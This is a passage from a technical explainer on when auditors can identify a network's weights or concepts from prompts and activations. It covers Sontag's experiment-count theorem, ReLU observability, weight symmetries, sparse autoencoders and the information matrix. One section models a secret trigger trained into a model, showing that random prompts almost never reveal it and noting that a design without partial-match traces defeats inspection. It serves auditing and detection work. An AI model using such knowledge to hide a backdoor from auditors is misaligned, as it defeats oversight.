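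To see why, suppose some weighted sum of the units' outputs stayed at zero along the whole path, so that the data could not determine that combination of weights. When the path crosses the boundary of one step unit, only that unit's output jumps, so the sum can stay at zero only if that unit's weight in the sum is zero. Since the path crosses every boundary, every weight in the sum must be zero, and no combination is left undetermined. If two units always switched together, their jumps could cancel, and the engineer would again know only a combination of their weights. ReLU units change slope at the boundary instead of jumping, so the path must also move in enough directions between crossings to reveal the slopes. For N units, the path needs N kinds of crossing rather than a visit to each of up to 2^N patterns.

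Switching also affects how many units someone must measure to recover a network's state. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its output doesn't show how negative the input was. A "leaky" ReLU preserves that information by outputting a fraction of the negative input, but the number of units needed still depends on how the network is connected. *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks* (2026) includes networks where observing one unit is enough to recover the whole state, and another that requires observing as many units as the largest number of connections into any one unit. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies the corresponding problem for ordinary ReLUs. These results matter for an auditor who can record only some activations, since one who can record them all already has the state.

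### Branches that random prompts miss

An auditor who doesn't know where a unit's boundary lies may never cross it. Suppose that part of a model becomes active only when the prompt contains one particular string of four tokens, as it might if someone had trained a secret trigger into the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of four. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 997 of them, so its chance of including the trigger is about

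997 / (6.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

A billion such prompts have about a one in six million chance of opening the branch at least once. The auditor would need about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ prompts for an even chance. Natural text improves the odds if the trigger is a common phrase and worsens them if it is a string that people never write.

The auditor can find the trigger with far fewer prompts by looking inside the model, if the trigger works in a simple way. Suppose a unit counts how many of the four tokens match, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 1 when all four tokens match and 0 otherwise, so three correct tokens give the same output as none. But the value before the ReLU rises from −3 to −2 when one token matches. An auditor who reads that value can test each position separately, which takes at most 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 prompts. A model could also detect the string without leaving any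 trace of partial matches, and then this search would fail.

### How many experiments are enough

*For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification*, by Sontag, covers a wide class of nonlinear systems with r unknown parameters and a continuous range of possible experiments. It shows that almost every set of 2r + 1 experiments can distinguish any two parameter values that some permitted experiment can distinguish. Choosing 2r + 1 experiments at random is therefore almost always as informative about the parameters as running every possible experiment.

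The theorem does not guarantee that every parameter is identifiable. Sontag illustrates this with a model of a cell that produces an enzyme and the corresponding messenger RNA. The model has five unknowns, so 11 random experiments are enough to learn everything that the permitted experiments can reveal, whichever kinds of experiment are permitted. If the experimenter can only let the cell run and measure the RNA at different times, some parameter values remain indistinguishable, even with unlimited measurements. If the experimenter can also add a substance that neutralises the enzyme, at a concentration that stays constant during each experiment, all five unknowns become identifiable.

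The number 2r + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of candidate parameter values, with r numbers each, has 2r degrees of freedom. If some experiment can distinguish the pair, the experiments that fail to do so are those where the two responses are equal, and this equation removes one dimension from the space of experiments. If q experiments all fail, they must satisfy q such equations, which remove q dimensions from the space of sets of q experiments. Letting the pair vary adds back at most 2r dimensions. When q = 2r + 1, the sets that fail for some distinguishable pair therefore have at least one dimension fewer than the space of all such sets, so a randomly chosen set avoids them with probability 1.

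No smaller number works for every system. Sontag gives an example with a single parameter a, where an experiment consists of choosing a number λ and reading

cos(a) + λ·sin(a) + λ²·e^a·sin(2a)

Each reading is a weighted sum of the three numbers cos(a), sin(a) and e^a·sin(2a). Any two readings stay the same when these numbers change along a certain direction in three-dimensional space. As a varies, the three numbers trace a curve, and Sontag proves that for any direction, some two points on the curve differ in that direction. So for any two experiments, some two values of a give the same results in both, although a third experiment would distinguish them. With three different values of λ, a change in any direction alters at least one reading.

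Easier tasks need fewer experiments. In almost all cases, r well-chosen experiments are enough to separate parameter values that are already close together. Testing one fully specified set of values against every alternative takes at most r + 1 random experiments. An explanation with 211 unknowns, as in the earlier example of 20 concepts with joint effects, would need at most 423 random experiments in general and 212 to test one specific version. If the explanation is linear in its unknowns, 211 suitable prompts determine them all.

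The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that the response is analytic and that measurements have no noise. A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that is zero over an interval must be zero everywhere, so an analytic system cannot have a branch that is exactly zero over a range of inputs and nonzero elsewhere. The theorem fails without analyticity. Sontag describes a system with one parameter, a threshold x, that responds only to inputs above x. For any finite set of experiments, two different thresholds above every tested input both give zero each time. No finite set is therefore enough to distinguish every pair of thresholds, even though a single input between any two would distinguish them. A ReLU with an unknown switching point has the same problem.

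Many language models use smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the GELU, which is analytic and so never completely off. But when the GELU's input is −10, its output is about −7.6 × 10⁻²³. If the model adds this to a number near 1 in double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, the sum rounds to the original number. In principle, a branch like this affects the output on almost every input, but no auditor can measure the effect, so the guarantee of 2r + 1 experiments is of no practical use.

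### When the experiments are texts

Token inputs also violate another condition of the theorem. The proof requires a connected, continuous space of experiments, where a random choice almost surely avoids the experiments that fail. Prompts form a discrete set, where nearly all experiments, or even all of them, can fail. For example, almost any two different real values of u determine a and b in a·u + b·u³, but if u can only be +1 or −1, no number of experiments can determine them. With the four-token trigger, all but one of 6.25 × 10¹⁸ strings fail.

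An auditor with full access can partly get around this. A language model first converts each token into a vector, and the auditor can feed in vectors that correspond to no token. The input space is then continuous, so the theorem applies again if the model is analytic and the arithmetic is exact. However, such inputs may distinguish two explanations that agree on every possible text. That difference is irrelevant to claims about how the model responds to text, but it may matter for claims about which mechanism the model uses.

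For prompts made of ordinary tokens, a simpler guarantee replaces Sontag's. If the auditor has a list of k explanations, and every two of them predict different readings on some prompt, then k − 1 prompts are enough to tell them all apart. As long as two explanations predict the same readings on every prompt so far, the auditor can add a prompt that separates them, and each such prompt increases the number of distinguishable groups by at least one. The auditor must choose these prompts deliberately, because random ones may never separate any explanations. The guarantee is also of little use when the list is enormous. If each explanation names a different four-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, then k is 6.25 × 10¹⁸.

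Sontag's theorem also assumes that every experiment starts from the same state. An auditor can easily meet this condition by starting a new prompt, whereas biologists can meet it only approximately.

### Identifying the weights of a network

Control theorists first applied excitation to neural networks to study training. In *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nar and Sastry (2019) examined two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. They showed that if the training examples that activate each hidden unit span the input space, then once training on squared error has converged, the network's output cannot change too sharply in response to small changes in the input.

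They also found that this condition is hard to meet in deeper networks. In a deep network without nonlinearities and with a single output, training with a common penalty on large weights drives every weight matrix to rank 1. Each layer then passes on only one direction, however varied or plentiful the input data. The result concerns a simplified network, but it gives an auditor a reason to check coverage in the activations instead of inferring it from the variety of the prompts, since no prompt can produce activations in a direction the model cannot reach.

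More recent work treats the weights as the hidden state to identify. In *Local Observability of a Class of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Yang, Lopez and Müller (2025) showed that the weights of two-layer ReLU networks are in general not locally observable, so no input sequence can distinguish them from all other weights nearby. They also gave conditions under which the weights are locally observable and a way to design suitable inputs. They extended the analysis to more general networks in *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026).

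Yang and colleagues' basic case has m inputs, n hidden ReLUs and one output. All output weights are fixed at 1, so the output is the sum of the hidden units. Measuring the output for one input gives one equation about the incoming weights of the units that are on, and no information about the weights of those that are off. The network has m·n unknown weights, so the engineer needs at least m·n inputs, which must also produce n linearly independent on/off patterns. Their design uses m linearly independent inputs for each of these patterns, which is always enough but not always necessary.

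A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how the design works. The first unit's incoming weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). The inputs (1, −1) and (2, −1) switch on only the first unit and give outputs of 1 and 2, from which the engineer can solve for its two weights. The inputs (−1, 1) and (−1, 2) do the same for the second unit. If both numbers in every input were positive, both units would always be on, and the engineer could learn only the sum of the two units' weights, no matter how much data there was.

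Some networks have too few patterns for any input data to identify their weights. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network with one input u and three hidden units with weights a, b and c. Without biases, which are constants added to each unit's input, all three units switch at u = 0. If a, b and c are positive, the output is (a + b + c)·u for positive u and zero otherwise, so only the sum is identifiable. Biases can help because they let the units switch at different points. The slope of the output then changes at each point by the weight of the unit that switches there.

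The design is circular, because the engineer needs the weights to know which inputs switch on which units. Yang and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that an input sequence designed for one set of weights also works for nearby weights, as long as each input still switches on the same units. An auditor who has the weight file doesn't face this problem. The auditor doesn't need to estimate the weights, but can use them to find inputs that make units switch separately, rather than relying on random prompts to do so.

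Yang and colleagues also limit the effect of errors. Within such a neighbourhood, the error in the part of the weights that the inputs determine is at most

2·ε·√N / σ

where ε is the largest error in any reading, N is the number of readings, and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs. In the two-unit example, suppose the engineer replaces (2, −1) with (1.01, −1), which is almost the same as the other input, (1, −1). The four inputs still satisfy the rank condition, but σ falls from about 0.38 to 0.005 and the limit on the error becomes about 77 times as large. Inputs can thus be rich enough in theory and nearly useless in practice.

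### Rescaling and other symmetries

So far the output weights have been fixed. If they too are unknown, a single ReLU contributes

v·max(0, w·u + b)

to the output, where w is its vector of incoming weights, b its bias and v its output weight. Doubling w and b doubles what comes out of the ReLU, and halving v restores the original contribution. This works for any positive factor and for every input u. Weights arbitrarily close to the true ones therefore produce identical outputs, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Yang and colleagues find the corresponding linear dependence in their equations and conclude that multi-layer ReLU networks in general fail the rank condition, whatever inputs the engineer uses.

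*Local Identifiability of Fully-Connected Feed-Forward Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (Vanelli and Hendrickx, 2024) proves an apparently opposite result. It studies layered networks of any depth in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, with no biases and with an analytic activation function f that satisfies f(0) = 0. For almost all such functions and almost all weights, inputs and outputs alone are enough to distinguish the weights from all others nearby. In linear networks, by contrast, an engineer must excite or measure every unit.

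The smallest case shows how a nonlinearity can help. Let an input x pass through a weight p, the function f, a second weight q and f again, and let f(x) = x + x². The output is a polynomial in x that begins

p·q·x + (p²·q + p²·q²)·x² + …

If the engineer finds that the first coefficient is 6 and the second is 48, then p·q = 6 and 6p + 36 = 48, so p = 2 and q = 3. If f had been linear, the engineer would have learned only the product p·q. Some nonlinear functions also leave p and q undetermined. Vanelli and Hendrickx note that with f(x) = x² the output is p⁴·q²·x⁴, so doubling p and dividing q by 4 leaves the output unchanged.

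The results are consistent once the activation function is taken into account. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the next weight can cancel the change. The function x + x² lacks this property because rescaling its input multiplies x and x² by different factors. The ReLU also falls outside Vanelli and Hendrickx's theorem because its corner at zero makes it non-analytic. The theorem applies to "almost all functions", which allows exceptions such as x and x², so it does not by itself establish whether a particular model's activation function is an exception.

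An engineer can remove the ReLU's rescaling symmetry by adopting a convention, for example that every output weight is either 1 or −1. A network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden ReLUs with biases and one output has 240 weights and biases, and this convention leaves 220 to determine. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, still changes no output. With an odd function such as the hyperbolic tangent, neither does reversing the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. These changes lead to distant sets of weights, so they rule out a unique answer overall but not local identifiability. A worse problem arises if two units have the same incoming weights and bias, because they then always produce the same number and only the sum of their outgoing weights is identifiable. Vanelli and Hendrickx's "almost all weights" excludes such cases.

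None of these theorems covers a transformer, which combines such layers with attention and normalisation. Transformers also have continuous symmetries that do not depend on the activation function. In each attention head, one matrix V extracts information from earlier tokens and another matrix O writes it into the residual stream. The head's output depends on these matrices only through their product O·V, so replacing V by S·V and O by O·S⁻¹ changes no output, for any invertible matrix S. Many current models also have feedforward units that multiply two signals, one of which is linear in the layer's input. Doubling that signal and halving the unit's outgoing weights also changes no output. Even the richest set of prompts could therefore identify a transformer's weights from its outputs only up to such changes.

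These symmetries affect even an auditor who has the weights, because they also change the activations. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, but the network still gives the same output for every input. So a large activation alone is not evidence that a unit matters. The product of the activation and the outgoing weight is a safer measure, because rescaling doesn't change it.

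Angles between directions can also differ between equivalent networks. Suppose one concept changes the activations of two ReLUs by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1), which is a perpendicular direction. Rescaling the second unit by 10 turns these into (1, 10) and (1, −10), which are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. An auditor who reports that a model represents two concepts in perpendicular directions is describing one of many equivalent versions of the network.

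## Theorems on separating concepts in a model's activations

A control engineer knows what goes into the system. An auditor who has labelled every prompt for every concept is in the same position, but auditors seldom have a complete list of the concepts a model uses, let alone labels for them. Suppose that

z = A·c

where z is an activation, c lists the values of all the concepts in a text, and A is a matrix with one column for each concept. Column k, written a_k, is the direction in which the activation moves when concept k changes. The auditor can record z but knows neither c nor A.

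### Why reconstruction does not separate concepts

An autoencoder is a network with two parts: an encoder that turns z into a list of features and a decoder that turns the features back into z. Suppose there are two concepts, sentiment and formality. An encoder that outputs c₁ and c₂ allows perfect reconstruction, with a₁ and a₂ as the decoder's columns. So does an encoder that outputs c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂, because

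a₁·c₁ + a₂·c₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)·(c₁ + c₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)·(c₁ − c₂)

A·c = (A·L)·(L⁻¹·c) for any invertible matrix L. Because this holds for every text, A and c cannot be uniquely recovered from their product, however varied the prompts are. This is a failure of structural identifiability, not of excitation, and an extra assumption can fix it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add the assumption that few features are active at once. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a sparsity penalty changes under every kind of mixing except reordering the features and reversing their signs. But the penalty can be lower for the wrong features. Suppose positive sentiment and food have perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE can describe a positive text about food with both features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one combined feature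 of length 1 at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. If the concepts usually occur together, the combined feature gives a lower penalty.

Older theorems on such decompositions guarantee a unique answer if the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes large overlaps between directions as "likely unavoidable" in large language models. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) relax this condition to cover only the combinations of features that occur in the data. They prove that, under the relaxed condition, two training runs find nearly the same features if reconstruction is accurate, feature strengths vary enough, and no two features always occur together. They also show that without a condition of this kind, even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can describe the same activations with different features.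 In addition, they trained ordinary SAEs repeatedly on a small language model, Pythia-160M. After they matched features between runs, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features active on a given activation overlapped by only about 40%. Disagreement this large shows that at least some of the features do not match real concepts, though agreement would not have proved that they do.

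### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply the sparsity assumption to changes instead. If two texts have activations z and z̃, then

δz = z̃ − z = A·δc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts. Concepts that stay the same drop out. Descriptions of a pretty pink matte frame and an ugly grey metallic one, both round, differ in three concepts and share at least two. Call the concepts that differ the pair's change set, S, and let V contain every concept that changes in at least one pair.

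A sparse shift autoencoder encodes δz as |V| features, one for each concept in V, and decodes them linearly. Its training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of active features at or below a limit β, which the theory sets to the true average number of changed concepts. The guarantee rests on these assumptions, of which Joshi and colleagues treat the last two as one:

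| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | z = A·c | Each concept moves the activation along one fixed direction, in proportion to its change |
| Injectivity | A_V·δ = 0 only if δ = 0 | No combination of changes in V leaves the activation where it was |
| Spanning changes | The vectors δc_V span ℝ^\|V\| | No weighted sum of the changes is zero in every pair |
| Varied change sets | For every k in V, the change sets without k together cover V \ {k} | For any two concepts, some pair changes one but not the other, and vice versa |
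| Continuous changes | Given S, δc_S has a probability density | The sizes of the changes vary freely, so weighted sums of them almost never cancel |

Here A_V contains only the columns of A for concepts in V. A_V can be injective only if V has no more concepts than the activation has entries. The full matrix A cannot be injective in a model with more concepts than entries, but an auditor can keep V small by comparing similar texts.

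Linear representation, injectivity and spanning changes are enough to recover the concepts up to a linear mixture. A decoder equal to A_V reconstructs every recorded difference exactly, so the best autoencoder must do so too. Because these differences span everything A_V can produce, the learned decoder must equal A_V·L for some invertible L. The auditor then knows the subspace in which the concepts lie, but not their individual directions. Each column of the decoder may combine all of these directions, so using one column as a steering vector could change every concept in V. To undo the mixing, the auditor would need labelled pairs that isolate each concept.

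With varied change sets, continuous changes and the limit on active features, the auditor does not need those labels. Each learned feature is a weighted sum of the changes in some group N of concepts. These changes almost never cancel, so the feature is active whenever any concept in N changes. Since L is invertible, the auditor can match every feature to a different concept j in its group. A feature is then active at least as often as its matched concept changes, and the limit β prevents it from being active more often. So whenever j stays the same, everything else in N stays the same too. But for any other concept i, there is some pair in which i changes and j does not, so i cannot belong to N. Each feature therefore tracks a single concept, and only the order and scale of the features remain unknown.

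### Testing the change sets

Let concepts 1, 2 and 3 be sentiment, formality and urgency. The table applies the test to two collections of pairs:

| Change sets in the data | Concept k | Concepts covered by the sets without k | Concepts required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3} | 1 | 3 | 2, 3 | Fails |
| | 2 | 3 | 1, 3 | Fails |
| | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Passes |
| {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} | 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Passes |
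| | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | Passes |
| | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Passes |

With {1,2} and {3}, sentiment and formality always change in the same pairs. Features equal to δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₁ − δ₂ are active in exactly the same pairs as δ₁ and δ₂, so the limit on active features does not rule them out. This holds even if sentiment and formality sometimes rise together and sometimes move in opposite directions. In that case the changes span all three dimensions and an auditor with labels could separate the concepts by ordinary regression, but an auditor without labels could not separate them.

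If the concepts that vary within each input pair are {1,2}, {2,3} or {1,3}, no pair isolates a concept, yet all three concepts are identifiable. Two of the true features are active in every pair. If δ₁ + δ₂ replaces δ₁, two features are still active for {1,2} and {1,3}, but three are active for {2,3}. If the sets are equally common, the average is 2.33, which exceeds the limit of 2. The same result follows geometrically, because differences from {1,2} pairs fill the plane containing a₁ and a₂, those from {2,3} pairs fill the plane containing a₂ and a₃, and the two planes meet only along a₂.

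The same collection can fail if the concepts are yes-or-no properties. Suppose every change is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Consider the features

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃, δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ and δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃

Each pair changes exactly two of the three concepts, and in each feature those two changes cancel half the time, leaving the feature at zero. On average 1.5 features are active, fewer than the 2 required when each feature matches one true concept, even though every feature here mixes all three. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that changes limited to a finite set of values violate their assumption. Graded concepts avoid the problem, and so do pairs that change only one concept, because there is no second change to cancel the first.

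Another failure is likely when an auditor pairs texts at random, which Joshi and colleagues suggest as a cheap source of data. Two random texts nearly always differ in length. If concept 1 is length and the change sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, then

a₁·δ₁ + a₂·δ₂ = a₁·(δ₁ + δ₂) + (a₂ − a₁)·δ₂

and the features on the right are active as often as those on the left. The feature for concept 2 still measures δ₂ correctly, but its steering vector, a₂ − a₁, also changes the length. An auditor could thus have an accurate detector and a contaminated steering vector for the same concept. Yao and colleagues warn more generally that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though software stores both as lists of the same size.

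Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) introduced the test in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* and applied it to the sets of features that different prediction tasks use. They conjecture that when the test fails, some groups of concepts remain mixed, as in the {1,2} and {3} example.

An auditor cannot run the test directly, because it requires knowing which concepts changed. The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows |V| and β. In their language-model experiments, Joshi and colleagues instead used as many features as the activation has entries. When they increased the number of features beyond |V|, the features matched the concepts much less well, but steering accuracy improved. They also found that the method recovered correlated concepts better than ordinary SAEs.

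### How many datasets are enough

Instead of pairing texts, an auditor can compare whole datasets collected under different conditions, which this literature calls environments. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, start from one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. Each filtered dataset favours texts in which certain concepts are close to chosen values, such as formal texts with mildly positive sentiment. Let yᵢ be the value of concept i, p₀ the probability density of the unfiltered data and pₑ that of filtered dataset e. Then

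ln pₑ − ln p₀ = Σᵢ (−½·Mₑᵢ·yᵢ² + Bₑᵢ·yᵢ) + constant

The environment-concept matrix M has entry Mₑᵢ = 1/σ² if dataset e filters on concept i and 0 otherwise, where σ measures how loose the filter is. Bₑᵢ is the filter's chosen value divided by σ², or 0 if there is no filter. An auditor can estimate the left side by training a classifier to distinguish filtered texts from unfiltered ones.

To identify n concepts, M must have rank n, so that the equations can separate the n squared terms. Some combination of the datasets must also cancel the squared terms while keeping every yᵢ. Together, these conditions require at least n + 1 filtered datasets plus the unfiltered one, and this total of n + 2 is typically enough. For any two concepts, there must also be a dataset that filters on the first but not the second, and another that filters on the second but not the first. The same requirement applies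 to change sets.

For three concepts, filters on {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} meet these conditions for almost any choice of values. With the unfiltered data, that makes five datasets, compared with the 2n + 1 = 7 needed by an older method of proof. Using only filters on {1,2} and {3} gives M a rank of 2, no matter how many datasets use them. The number of datasets required depends on how many concepts the auditor cares about, not on how many things vary in the texts. Rajendran and colleagues give an example with five concepts among 1,000 hidden dimensions, where seven datasets are enough instead of about 1,000. Their theorem also allows the observed data to be a nonlinear function of the hidden variables, as long as different hidden values always produce different data. In simulations with nonlinear functions, the average correlation between recovered and true concept values fell from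 0.96 for two concepts to 0.87 for four.

Far fewer environments can be enough if an experimenter can hold concepts fixed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. For every two concepts, each must be held fixed in some environment where the other varies. This means that if we list the environments that hold each concept fixed, no concept's list can contain another's. Six environments give 20 lists of three, none of which contains another, so they can separate 20 concepts. Each environment then holds ten concepts fixed and lets ten vary. Ten environments can separate 252 concepts. Lee and colleagues also require one environment without interventions. If only one concept could be held fixed at a time, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to the number of concepts.

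The method finds each concept's direction by intersecting subspaces, like the planes that met along a₂. It does not require knowing which concepts each environment held fixed, but it assumes that the activations are an exact linear function of the concepts and that fixed concepts do not vary at all. A prompt writer can hold a text's language fixed, but can hardly hold its formality exactly fixed. Even with few environments, the method can need many prompts. The error in the recovered directions shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes about four times as many, and more still if some directions are nearly parallel.

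Collecting text from different sources is easier than holding concepts fixed, but it can leave an ambiguity that no number of sources removes. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) studies linear systems in which hidden variables influence each other with strengths that differ between environments. It shows that, under some conditions on the noise, d sufficiently different environments are enough to recover which of d variables influence which. But if topic influences formality and everything that formality influences, the recovered "formality" may be a mixture of formality and topic. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable in their setting. An experimenter who could set formality independently of topic would remove the influence that causes the ambiguity.

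### Where the likeness to control theory ends

Spanning changes are the counterpart of persistent excitation of order 1, and the environment-concept matrix must pass a similar rank test. An engineer testing for persistent excitation, however, records the input. *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (Rajendran, Reizinger and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear system in which the engineer chooses only the variance of each random input in each environment and never sees the input itself. If two inputs have equal variances, any rotation of them has the same statistics, so the engineer cannot tell from the outputs which direction belongs to which input.

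The remedy is to change the variances. For each environment e and input i, the paper computes

Δₑᵢ = 1/(variance in environment e) − 1/(variance in the base environment)

and requires the matrix Δ to have one independent column for each input. With two inputs, variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) are enough, because the last two environments give the independent rows (−0.75, 0) and (0, −0.75). The engineer can then identify the system's responses up to the order and scale of the inputs. If the engineer recorded the inputs, correlations between inputs and outputs would be enough, and this extra variation would be unnecessary.

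The theorems about concepts treat each activation, or each pair of texts, as a separate observation, so they do not show how an early token affects a later one.

A design that suits an engineer can be useless to an auditor who has no labels. A random input that changes every component at every step is excellent for identifying a linear system. Pairs of texts in which every concept changes reveal the subspace that contains the concepts, but they give only one change set, {1, 2, …, |V|}. If there is more than one concept, that set fails the test for all of them, so the auditor needs pairs in which some concepts stay the same.

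### Is the representation linear?

All of the sparse shift autoencoder's guarantees depend on the linear assumption z = A·c. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that experiments overwhelmingly support approximately linear directions for meaningful concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds abundant evidence that linear directions approximate some concepts well, but it calls the claim that all features have universal, separable linear directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

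Some concepts are linear but need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days and months in circles. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday is at an angle of 51 degrees to the step from Tuesday to Wednesday and 154 degrees to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector represents "one day later". An auditor could look for the plane that contains the circle, but neither of the plane's two axes will probably have a meaning of its own.

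Other representations are curved. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites research that found that language models represent character counts on curved surfaces. It also reports that in text-to-image models, moving steadily along a linear direction can leave an attribute unchanged for a while and then switch it abruptly, whereas suitable prompts produce the intermediate stages. A sparse shift autoencoder might represent such a curve with several features, each valid over part of the range, and an auditor could mistake these features for separate concepts.

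Interactions between concepts are a more serious problem, because unchanged concepts no longer drop out of the difference between two activations. If the sentiment-and-food formula a·c₁ + b·c₂ has the extra term g·c₁·c₂, making a text positive moves the activation by a if the text is not about food and by a + g if it is. Treating the product c₁·c₂ as a third concept makes the formula linear again. But if both concepts are yes-or-no properties, the product always changes by the same amount as sentiment in a food text, which violates the assumption of continuous changes.

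Injectivity can fail even when every concept has a fixed direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where changing one inevitably affects the others. If their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then raising the third concept by 1 and lowering the other two by 1 leaves the activation unchanged. No prompts can help an auditor who sees only these two dimensions distinguish these two cases. If the concepts are separate at another layer, the auditor can measure them there.

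An auditor who can label two concepts can check for interactions between them with four versions of a text, one for each combination. If the representation is linear, making the text positive moves the activation by the same vector whether or not the text is about food:

z(1,1) − z(0,1) = z(1,0) − z(0,0)

If the two sides differ by more than the variation between similarly worded texts, the theorem does not apply to those concepts at that layer. If they agree, this is evidence of linearity only for the values tested, so the auditor should include mild opinions as well as very positive ones.

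## Optimal experiment design: choosing inputs for the information they give

The theorems so far set conditions that inputs either meet or fail. An auditor also needs to know how precise the answer will be, because inputs can pass a rank test and still be nearly useless, as (1, −1) and (1.01, −1) were for the two-unit network. Statisticians and engineers predict this precision with the information matrix. Optimal experiment design means choosing inputs that make this matrix large.

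### The information matrix

Suppose each reading equals f(x; θ) plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ², where x is the input and θ lists the unknown parameters. For prompt i, let gᵢ be the vector of sensitivities, which says how much the predicted reading changes per unit change in each parameter. The Fisher information matrix is

M = (1/σ²)·Σᵢ gᵢ·gᵢᵀ

Each prompt adds a term to the sum. M⁻¹ is the smallest covariance matrix that unbiased estimates of the parameters can have, so its diagonal entries are the lowest variances those estimates can reach. If the inputs leave some combination of parameters undetermined, M has no inverse.

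To rank designs, an experimenter has to reduce M to one number. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, mention the determinant and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The volume of the region where the parameters probably lie is proportional to 1/√det(M). Changing a parameter's units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking.

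For an auditor, the error variance σ² comes from everything in the text that the formula leaves out, such as its wording, its length and the names in it. Repeating a prompt gives the same activation and adds no information, so N must count different texts. The formula holds only if the omitted features vary independently of the concepts under study.

### What correlation between concepts costs

Take two concepts again, such as sentiment and food, but code each as +1 when present and −1 when absent:

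z = β₀ + β₁·c₁ + β₂·c₂ + error

Adding concept 1 to a text now changes the reading by 2β₁. Let each concept be present in half of the N prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between them. (In the earlier steering calculation, ρ was the share of prompts in which the labels agree. If that share is s, the correlation is 2s − 1.) The sensitivities are simply the values of the concepts, and because each concept averages zero, the baseline β₀ does not affect the other two estimates. For β₁ and β₂,

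M = (N/σ²) × [1, ρ; ρ, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The determinant is N²(1 − ρ²)/σ⁴, which is largest at ρ = 0. Inverting M gives

variance of each effect = σ² / (N(1 − ρ²))

An auditor who wants a standard error of 0.05σ therefore needs 400/(1 − ρ²) prompts:

| Correlation ρ | Prompts in which the labels agree | Cost relative to ρ = 0 | Prompts needed (about) | Of these, prompts in which the labels differ |
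|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 | 533 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.3 | 2,105 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 50 | 20,100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | Unlimited | No number is enough | 0 |

At high correlations, the auditor needs about 100 prompts in which the labels differ. Such prompts are rare, so finding that many means collecting thousands of others. Writing them takes much less work. If an auditor has 1,000 matched prompts, half with both concepts and half with neither, then adding 100 mismatched prompts, 50 with only the first concept and 50 with only the second, lowers ρ from 1 to 0.82. The combined set gives the same precision as 364 prompts with no correlation.

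The matched prompts do improve the estimate of β₁ + β₂, whose variance, 2σ²/(N(1 + ρ)), falls as ρ rises. The variance of β₁ − β₂ is 2σ²/(N(1 − ρ)), which is 19 times as large at ρ = 0.9. The errors in the two estimates also have a correlation of −ρ, so a sample of prompts that overstates the effect of sentiment probably understates the effect of food. If the larger estimated effect switches from one concept to the other between samples, an auditor should suspect that the concepts are correlated. The trace of M would not reveal this correlation, because it equals 2N/σ² at every value of ρ, including 1.

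With more than two concepts, the factor becomes 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a concept's variance that a linear formula can predict from all the others. Checking concepts in pairs can miss this dependence. If nine independent concepts contribute equally to a text's length and nothing else does, length correlates at only 0.33 with each of them, but together they predict it perfectly. R² is then 1, and no number of prompts can separate the effect of length from theirs.

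### Crossing the concepts

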